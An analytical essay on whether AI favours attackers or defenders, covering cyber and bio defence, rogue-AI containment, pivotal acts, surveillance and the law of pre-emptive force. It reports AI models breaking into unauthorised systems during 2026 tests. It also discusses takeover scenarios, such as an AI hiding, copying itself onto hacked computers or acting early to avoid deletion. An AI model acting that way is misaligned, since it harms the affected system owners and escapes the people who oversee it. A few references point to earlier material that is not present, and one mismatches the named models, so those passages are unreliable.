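Better AI for everybody helps both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious who gains more. Researchers discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm with a technology compared with preventing or limiting that harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) recommends spending less time deciding which side the balance favours and more time pushing it towards defence, partly because the term can refer to cost, damage or the incentive to attack.

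Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens in ground invasions and the search for software flaws when both sides increase their effort. In both cases, the extra effort favoured the attacker at first and the defender once effort was high enough.

In the software model, a program has *N* flaws that nobody has found. The attacker and the defender search independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If the attacker makes effort *A* and the defender makes effort *D*, and neither is more than *N*, the expected number of useful flaws is

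*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender also finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both make more effort, the defender eventually finds almost every flaw, leaving the attacker few to use. A head start for the defender makes the dangerous period milder. By the same formula, if the defender always makes twice the attacker's effort, the attacker never has more than 1.25 useful flaws, and has none once its own effort reaches 5.

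This pattern holds only if the defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, a quarter of the missiles get through. One gets through when the attacker fires four, and 100 get through when it fires 400, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

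Defenders may also be unable to find every flaw in software, since programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated searching would clearly favour defence only if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared. But automated tools may be more likely than people to find the same flaws as one another, which would help defenders.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a less reassuring result. In its model, an attacker's AI makes attacks more effective and also degrades the defender's AI. The second effect grows with the amount of defensive AI, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose it by investing more. Both results come from equations, not records of real attacks, and each may be right about different defences. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, but an AI that watches for intruders gives them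 another system to fool.

### Computer security

Defenders have made progress in finding flaws. In a contest that the American defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, the finalists' automated security systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. In April 2026 Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws in its Firefox browser that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla had used the model before the public could, as the head-start argument recommends, and users only had to accept an update.

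After a defender finds a flaw, somebody still has to write a repair, test it and get users to install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out these steps. In it, a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender knows about it. But publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was, as happened with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. If AI finds flaws faster but repairs reach users no sooner, attackers will have more chances to learn about a flaw from its repair and exploit it before users install the repair.

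*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines how a defender should divide its money between finding weaknesses and responding to break-ins. The defender chooses first, and the attacker then decides how hard to attack. When attacks are very cheap, the defender does best to put all its extra money into response. When deterrence first becomes worthwhile, deterring the attacker costs 2.58 units if the defender can invest in both, and 3.40 if it can improve only discovery. Faster repair also reduces how long an intruder can stay in a system, even when attacking is still worthwhile. This would help a lot against spies and thieves, but less against someone who can do all the damage in an hour.

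Installing software repairs quickly is itself risky. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. No attacker was involved. An organisation that installs every repair within hours has little time to catch such a mistake.

Speed still matters a great deal. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach is very sensitive to how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets through each defence. Suppose a system has ten layers of defence, and that detection and intrusion each happen at a constant rate, with detection's rate twice as high. The intruder then gets past one layer undetected a third of the time, and past all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. If the two rates become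 equal, the intruder gets past all ten once in 1,024 attempts, and the defender would need about sixteen layers to be as safe as before.

Defenders can also slow attackers down on purpose. A bank can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast data leaves its network, or lock an account after several failed logins. Attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

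These advantages help only the organisations that use them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's later, defensive stage arrives only if defenders invest. The largest technology companies do, but a small water company may not. If *D* stays at zero in the formula above, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, however good the defensive tools on the market are.

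Attacks on a few badly defended water companies would fall far short of a global catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely not had the strategic effects people expected, though he thinks AI will change some of the reasons for this. The attackers in those operations were human, and they included states with far more staff than any small group.

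During tests in 2026, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models broke into real victims' systems that nobody had directed them to attack. These break-ins are the closest thing to evidence about AI attackers acting without such direction. But the Claude models were not trying to hide, so the break-ins are weak evidence of how well defenders would do against an AI that was.

### Biology

Biology looks worse for defenders. Pilz and colleagues suspect that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The slowest steps come after a cure is designed and happen outside the computer.

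The covid-19 pandemic illustrates the delays. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in December. Testing and manufacturing took up most of those eleven months, and much of the world waited a good deal longer. By the end of 2020 the virus had killed at least 1.8 million people. A far better AI for designing vaccines would have saved only a few days, unless it also helped shorten the trials or speed up production.

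Since then, health organisations have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That is ambitious, but an outbreak can grow enormously in 100 days. If 100 people are infected at the start and the number doubles every five days, the total passes 100 million after 20 doublings. If cleaner air, masks and isolation stretch the doubling time to ten days, the total is about 100,000. Real outbreaks don't grow this regularly, partly because frightened people stay at home, but the calculation shows why defences that work before anyone has identified the pathogen are valuable.

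Defenders are at this disadvantage only once something is spreading. Before that, the attacker has to do the slow physical work, which is where Aum failed. DNA companies and the police can also intervene during this work, and AI could help them recognise a suspicious order or connect several small ones. An AI without human accomplices would have to deceive or pay people to do the laboratory work, or control machines that could do it, and each of these would give defenders another chance to notice.

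### When nobody controls the attacker

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) considers whether powerful AIs that are under control could protect the world from one that isn't. He concludes that they would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a good AI enough to let it do what is necessary.

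Trust is a difficult problem because the people who withhold it may be acting sensibly. Suppose a defensive AI asks for control of a country's power grid because it expects an attack within the hour. An AI trying to seize power might make the same request. If the grid's operators take a day to check, they may be too late, but agreeing at once leaves them with no protection against a defensive AI that has gone wrong.

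Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum analysis from 2025, notes that a hostile AI could copy itself onto hacked computers, spend stolen money and manipulate people, while the owners of a defensive AI would be liable if it did the same. A government could give its own AI wider powers, but these would be dangerous if the AI or the government misused them. But defenders can openly raise money, hire staff and ask the police or an internet company for help.

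Byrnes does not expect better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society to be enough. He sees only a few alternatives, all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from creating an AGI. They could hand the defence over to friendly AIs that they could no longer correct or switch off. Or they could build an enormous defensive system after an AI disaster had made it politically acceptable, provided they were still able to. He thinks none of these is likely, and that a mistake in carrying one out could itself be disastrous.

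His conclusion depends on how capable the hostile AI is compared with the defenders. A small group's AI would probably be weaker than the best ones and might be fairly easy to contain. But a weaker attacker could still win if it found a form of attack that was very hard to defend against. The 2025 forum analysis makes this point about layered defences, which work when an attacker has to get past every layer but fail when it can choose a different route, such as releasing a pathogen against defenders who have excellent computer security.

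*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if society could stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm, it would no longer matter much whether the AI was misaligned or was obeying a terrorist, a rogue state or a power-hungry company. Even openly released AI would then no longer threaten humanity's existence. The post cites RAND researchers who are optimistic about designing practical safeguards for American infrastructure. Hardening that worked would be the most complete defence against the mad scientist, but nobody can test the safeguards against a superintelligence beforehand.

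### A hostile owner with an obedient AI

The alignment researcher Seth Herd thinks the world would be in danger even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because obedience is probably easier to achieve than good values and because the people in charge like power. If AI improves fairly slowly, an owner who attempted a pivotal act to stop everybody else's projects would have to rely on sabotage and risk nuclear war. Many owners would therefore hold back, and more and more people would have an AGI that could improve itself.

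Herd argues that someone would eventually order their AGI to hide, build its own factories, make itself more intelligent and attack when ready. Better network security would not help much, because the AI could prepare its attack elsewhere, perhaps underground. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with a growing number of players. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins.

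A commenter objected that this argument contradicts itself. If the first attacker wins, a careful owner could attack first and prevent any later attack. If attacks are too weak for that, a malicious owner can't secure control of the world either. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but replied that decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, while ruthless people wouldn't. After the discussion he decided that the first groups with such an AI would probably try to stop the others after all, despite the danger. He also thought a handful of governments might avoid disaster for a while, as the nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far.

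Herd's scenario seems more plausible for a state than for a small group. While a hidden AI is growing, large companies' AIs are growing too, and those companies can buy chips and electricity openly. Hiding makes sense only if the advantage of surprise outweighs the resources the attacker gives up. A state could conceal a large factory on its own territory, but a group with sixteen H100s would start very far behind.

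Herd also cites Eli Tyre's analysis of when somebody would need to act pre-emptively. The decisive form of conflict must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody must be able to prepare for it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold, because attackers will look for methods that meet them. If the more intelligent side wins, though, a small group with a second-rate AI should lose. Such a group is dangerous mainly where a cheap attack beats a superior defender, and biology is the most worrying known candidate.

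### Would a clumsy attempt come first?

A failed attack could persuade people to prepare for a stronger one. Some writers doubt that a misaligned AI would give such a warning, because a clever one would wait until it was sure to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons it might act too soon. If the AI expected its developer to delete it, it might prefer a small chance of success to none. It might have a much smaller goal than taking over the world. Or it might be overconfident.

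The break-ins during tests in 2026 were warnings of this limited kind, and they led to investigations. But they were warnings about recklessness, and may not help anyone recognise an AI that is deliberately hiding. People can also learn only from the failures they notice, so they will learn most about AIs that are bad at concealment.

Defenders have a mixed record against human attackers. In November 1988 a student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended and disabled perhaps a tenth of the early internet. Within weeks, the American government funded the first computer emergency response team. But after Aum's sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto, the police spent months suspecting a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the victims. The cult attacked Tokyo nine months after the Matsumoto attack.

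### Stopping an AI that is already spreading

Governments facing a worldwide attack might not know whether an AI or a person was behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. A government that guessed wrong could start a war over an attack by an AI that a small group had released.

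Many participants in the exercise thought current capabilities would not be enough. They said an effective response might be nearly impossible once a rogue AI had spread as widely as in the scenario. They wanted faster ways to analyse an attack, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. These judgements did not come from a technical test.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A windowless metal-sided building could weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers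 could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Another option is to shut down the internet. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers for the internet's address system are American, so that system might be relatively easy to shut down. Most address lookups would probably fail after a day. But the address system exists mainly because people find names easier to use than numbers, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would be much harder, because there are more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

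The last option is to release other AI tools against the rogue AI. Some would multiply and use up the computing power it needed, and others would hunt for its copies and delete them. Vermeer considers both speculative, and the tools might get out of control themselves. He concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on preventing such an emergency and planning together before one happens.

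He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would probably be better whenever the authorities knew where the AI was running. Such measures may often be possible against a small group's system. A model the size of Kimi K3 could not easily spread across home computers, so it would need large servers. The companies that own most of those servers could switch them off. This protection will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

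## Is acting first more dangerous than the threat?

If nobody can reliably stop a dangerous AI once it starts spreading, it makes sense to act before anyone builds one. But a defensive AI could itself go wrong, and a government that bombs another country's laboratory could start a war. Supporters and critics of pre-emptive defence mostly disagree about how much danger it would add.

### How safe the defence has to be

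Let *R* be the probability that a small actor causes a global catastrophe if nobody acts pre-emptively. Let *e* be the share of that risk the defence removes, and *q* the probability that the defence itself causes a catastrophe. (This *q* is not the survival probability used earlier for a team that holds back.) The defence avoids causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *q*, and a risk of (1 − *e*)*R* from small actors then remains. The total risk with the defence is therefore

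*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*)*R*.

Pre-emption helps only if this total is less than *R*. Moving the terms with *q* to one side gives *q*[1 − (1 − *e*)*R*] < *eR*, so the condition is

*q* < *eR* / (1 − (1 − *e*)*R*).

| Risk from small actors (*R*) | Highest acceptable *q* if the defence removes half the risk | Highest acceptable *q* if it removes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 4% |
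| 20% | 11% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% | 44% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Whatever their values, the limit on *q* is never higher than *R*, so a defence is not worth building if it is as likely as the small actors to cause a catastrophe, however well it works.

*R* should be the risk that remains after less drastic measures. Suppose screening DNA orders, tracking chips and patching software faster would reduce the risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. A team that still used 20 per cent would accept a defence about four times as dangerous as it should. Supporters of pre-emption can reply that an AI able to stop small actors would also stop reckless companies and states, so *R* should include the risk from them too. That is fair and could greatly raise the level of danger a team should accept, but the case for pre-emption would then depend mainly on the risk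 from large developers.

The model counts only global catastrophes, so it leaves out smaller harms, such as a limited war, and the liberty people would lose even if the defence worked perfectly. It also assumes that pre-emption doesn't change *R*, although a plan to act first could speed up everybody else.

### A defence built in a hurry

A team that fears someone else will finish first has a reason to stop testing early. Suppose its AI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and each three-month round of testing halves that. Suppose also that each month of waiting adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of a hostile AI appearing elsewhere. Two rounds are worth the wait, because they reduce the danger from the team's own AI by 20 points and then 10, while each adds 6 points of outside risk. A third would reduce the danger by only 5, so the team should launch with it at 10 per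 cent. If the team wrongly believes that waiting adds 5 points a month, it will stop after one round and launch at 20 per cent.

The task makes mistakes more dangerous. An AI that disables other projects has to break into computers or destroy equipment, and it must recognise when it has the wrong target or should stop. Claude Mythos 5, which broke into real systems during tests in 2026, did badly at recognising either. Anthropic did not build it as a global defender, so its failure rate is not an estimate of *q*. But incidents like this make it hard to believe that anyone could currently show that *q* is below 4 per cent.

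### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that a plan to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force does harm long before anyone can carry it out. An institution with this plan would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries. These recruits would struggle to cooperate with outsiders and, as the team grew, to trust one another. Once they had powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them.

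Other companies would probably learn of the plan from staff who left, and would then have a reason to race harder. They might also fear for their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could hurt people by mistake.

Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first successful developer must therefore attack the others. A company close to AGI would probably already have other surprising capabilities. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Critch also thinks humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but that AI developers should not build them.

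A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* replied that people who favour pivotal acts are mostly just more pessimistic about persuading institutions. Saying that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if the United Nations won't listen. The history of gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, gives this pessimism some support. The risks are easy to explain and little money depends on the research, yet there is no worldwide ban. The United States has at times suspended federal funding for some of the work.

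In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions and states bring about the change together, in small steps. He thought this would be safer and less alarming than a single drastic act, though he did not predict that it would succeed. One of his examples was a much more secure internet, with a network of pulse devices that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

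Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the post's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used the example of burning all graphics processors to be frank about how scary such plans are. He is right that a shared system also needs enforcement, but it matters who enforces it. A secret team in a company answers to almost nobody, whereas voters and courts can sometimes remove government officials.

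Another commenter distinguished making a project safer from making the world safer. A developer that rules out a pivotal act makes its own project less dangerous but may leave the world exposed to somebody else's. Similarly, early in the covid-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked many tests for the virus, which reduced the risk that a bad test would hurt someone, but the resulting shortage did far more harm. The commenter therefore wanted people to discuss pivotal acts openly, in case one proves necessary. Public discussion would avoid much of the harm Critch describes, which comes mainly from companies adopting such a plan.

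### How rivals might respond

An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could still look like aggression to other governments. A government that expected a foreign AI to take control of its defences or override its laws would have little reason to care that the makers called it friendly, and no easy way to check. Even an AI designed only to block other AIs would need enough power to defeat them, and its makers might later give it other orders.

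States have only sometimes attacked a rival's nuclear programme to stop it from getting the bomb. The United States did not bomb the Soviet programme before the first Soviet test in 1949. It considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before the Chinese test in 1964, but did not attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. An AI expected to give its builder permanent control over everyone would be more threatening than a rival's first bomb, so these cases may understate the danger of a pre-emptive attack.

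IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction of sabotage into three claims and examines the grounds for each. This is useful because the prediction can fail in several ways. A rival might not notice the project, doubt that it was close to success, or fear retaliation more than the project itself. But a team that relies on any of these is risking other people's lives.

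Faster competition can do damage even if nobody attacks. Suppose the plan makes other developers hurry, and the more capable models they release raise the risk posed by small actors from 20 to 30 per cent. Suppose also that the project has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, and that its AI would be perfectly safe and remove 80 per cent of the risk, leaving 6 per cent. The total risk is then 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 30%, or 22.8 per cent, slightly higher than the 20 per cent if the project had never started.

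In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (hosted by Google Research), Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe a similar problem with advanced nanotechnology, which they call a Hobbesian trap. Engineers could simulate weapons and defences long before anyone could build them, so each side would know what was coming and might strike first for fear that the other would. The three would like all sides to deploy a shared, openly designed defence at the same moment, but they admit that they see no simple way to reach that moment safely.

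### "Someone worse will build it"

Developers often answer these objections by saying that someone worse will build the AI if they don't. This may be true, but any developer can say it, including a reckless one who may believe it just as sincerely. OpenAI's founders were partly worried about what Google would do with AI. Some OpenAI researchers later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. Whether or not each group was right, the fear that someone worse would build AI helped create two more leading developers.

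The Manhattan Project is the usual precedent. Bostrom notes that many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union, helped by spies in the project, tested its own bomb four years after the war. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, observes that there were plausible arguments for both joining the project and bombing Japan, since each might have prevented something worse. He prefers principles that still work even if the person following them has misjudged the situation. They should help people find out whether they need to race, and limit the damage if they race unnecessarily.

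An AI project could apply this by stating in advance what evidence would make it stop, such as a finding by outside inspectors that the feared rival is years behind. If no finding would change the project's plans, fear of the rival isn't its real reason for continuing.

Building first also helps only if it stops the second builder. Suppose a careful team's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless team's has a 50 per cent chance. If the careful team finishes first but can't stop the other, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the careful team had built nothing.

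### Who controls a defence that works

A successful defence gives enormous power to whoever directs it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* points out that the people in charge of an obedient AI will, almost by definition, somewhat prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole. If obedience is also easier to achieve than good values, they will have a respectable excuse for choosing obedience.

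Until now, even dictators have needed other people to carry out their orders. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. An obedient AI would carry out such an order. Its first controllers might be decent people, but their successors would inherit the same power.

Peterson and colleagues object to making even a well-designed AI a "benevolent dictator". They think political philosophy made progress when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be a single ruler. In their view, civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines that mostly deal with one another voluntarily, and it is relatively safe because it has no single goal and can accommodate many. They would add AI to this system as many agents that work for different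 owners and keep one another in check. They argue that designers who can control the first AGI well enough to give it a good goal can instead use that control to prevent it from taking over and to spread the technology.

This would protect people against the first builder, but less so against the mad scientist. Designers who can restrain their own AI may not be able to restrain one built by a stranger, and wide distribution would also put powerful AI in malicious hands. Peterson and colleagues therefore rely on secure computers, where an AI could act only within rules it was unable to break. They acknowledge that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, and that the industry has not adopted them because so much existing software would need replacing. They suggest growing secure systems gradually inside the old ones, much as building codes require owners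 to strengthen buildings against earthquakes when they renovate, but AI may develop too quickly for such a gradual change.

The proposed shield against nanotechnology is also less decentralised than it first appears. Many independent watchers would monitor one another, but together they would have "an effective monopoly of force", and somebody would still have to write the rules they enforced. Dividing control among many parties is very valuable because it makes this power harder to abuse, but it doesn't remove the power.

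### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that one reason to want surveillance and strong global governance is that they would protect against most cheap weapons of mass destruction. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is. He explicitly gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. Some critics nevertheless read him as recommending worldwide surveillance even if there is only a small chance that the world is vulnerable. His paper partly invites this reading, because its summary says that general protection against such weapons would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

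Bostrom also lists serious dangers of surveillance and world government. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to show that there was a better way to live.

Critics reasonably object even to his limited claim, because surveillance prevents a catastrophe only if the government uses it for that purpose. Governments have caused some of history's worst disasters. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed at least 15 million people, and probably many more. A world government would have reasons to crush opponents and develop dangerous weapons to stay in power, and no foreign state could intervene. In the decision model, a permanent tyranny would count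 towards *q*.

Mistakes are a problem even for a well-meaning government. Bostrom mentions that a frightened state might imprison anyone judged, from unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

Even a ratio of a hundred innocent people to each plotter would be hard to achieve. Suppose there are 800 plotters among 8 billion people, and a system detects 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 792 plotters and 8 million innocent people, or about 10,000 innocent people for each plotter. To reach a hundred to one, it could flag only about one innocent person in 100,000. Officers could investigate before arresting anyone, but they would have 8 million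 cases, and a plotter might need only a few days to act.

Better design could reduce the danger of abuse. Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to approve any use of the system, and that each official should see only the information needed for a particular decision. Peterson and colleagues compare three approaches. A government can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens can watch the government in return, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. Automated monitors can hide all information from people unless it meets criteria agreed in advance, which protects privacy, but such monitors are difficult to build.

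The US National Security Agency tried something like the third approach in a programme called ThinThread. It encrypted data about individuals, and officials could read the data only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. Such safeguards work only while the government chooses to keep them. According to Peterson and colleagues, the programme was cancelled just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without the protections eventually replaced it.

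Nielsen is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy, given the record of secret police such as the Stasi and the KGB, but he asks whether surveillance could increase freedom. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about a typical East German, yet companies like Apple have done surprisingly little harm with such information. He does not yet have a design, but he proposes looking for "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave ordinary liberties alone. He finds it encouraging that most past systems had little outside oversight, because this means many obvious improvements remain untried.

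A reliable system would take years to build, so Bostrom considers having governments build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he admits this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is plausible, but it deserves the same suspicion as other versions of "someone worse will build it".

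### When force is lawful

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually trace the standard to 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, insisted that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide by the law firm ARROWS, concludes that preventive strikes against distant threats are generally illegal.

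| Test | What it requires | The difficulty with a foreign AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | An attack is about to happen | Nobody may know whether the AI is dangerous, or when it will be |
| Necessity | Nothing short of force would work | Police, inspectors or a power cut might stop it |
| Proportionality | No more force than the defence needs | Disabling one cluster might pass, but destroying the world's chips would harm countless innocent owners |
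| Authority | A state defending itself, or the Security Council | A company has no right to attack a competitor |

Just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when war is justified, uses similar tests but can be less strict about timing. The philosopher Michael Walzer would allow a state to strike first if an enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing for it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. A cult that was training an AI to kill people could meet these conditions well before it finished. A sincere builder, who intends no harm, would not meet the first condition, even if the project was just as deadly. Most versions of the theory also require a reasonable chance of success, which a strike lacks if copies of the model exist elsewhere.

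Past cases show why the tests are strict. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Intelligence about an AI project could easily be worse, because a dangerous training run may look much like a harmless one.

Supporters of a halt want to change what counts as self-defence. *Article XII*, part of a draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have states recognise superintelligence anywhere as a threat to all of them. It cites the UN Charter's right of self-defence and argues that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Scher and colleagues would use force only as a last resort, only to prevent superintelligence, and only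 until the threat is gone. They prefer to write the threat of force into the agreement so that they can specify when it is acceptable, which may help prevent misuse. These limits deal fairly well with necessity and proportionality, but not with imminence. States that sign can consent to enforcement on their own territory, but not on the territory of a country that stays out.

Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, would loosen the law much further. They argue that the law should let AI systems authorise pre-emptive self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent, partly because such systems would change how states judge necessity and last resort. They call this position highly provocative. Applying it to dangerous AI would be especially risky, since one AI's mistaken prediction about another could start a war.

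*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes an approach that does not need force. It argues that the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious dangers before the evidence is certain, obliges states to regulate AI and cooperate with one another. People could bring cases before human rights courts, as campaigners have done over climate change. Litigation would be slow and couldn't stop a hidden group, but it could push a negligent government to start looking for such groups.

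Stopping most small groups would not raise the question of war. If the government of the country they work in is willing to act, its police can get a warrant, seize the computers and arrest the people involved. The case is harder when the government can't or won't act, because lawyers disagree about when another state may then use force on its territory. A private company that hacked or destroyed a competitor's machines would be committing a crime in nearly every country, even if its fears were justified.
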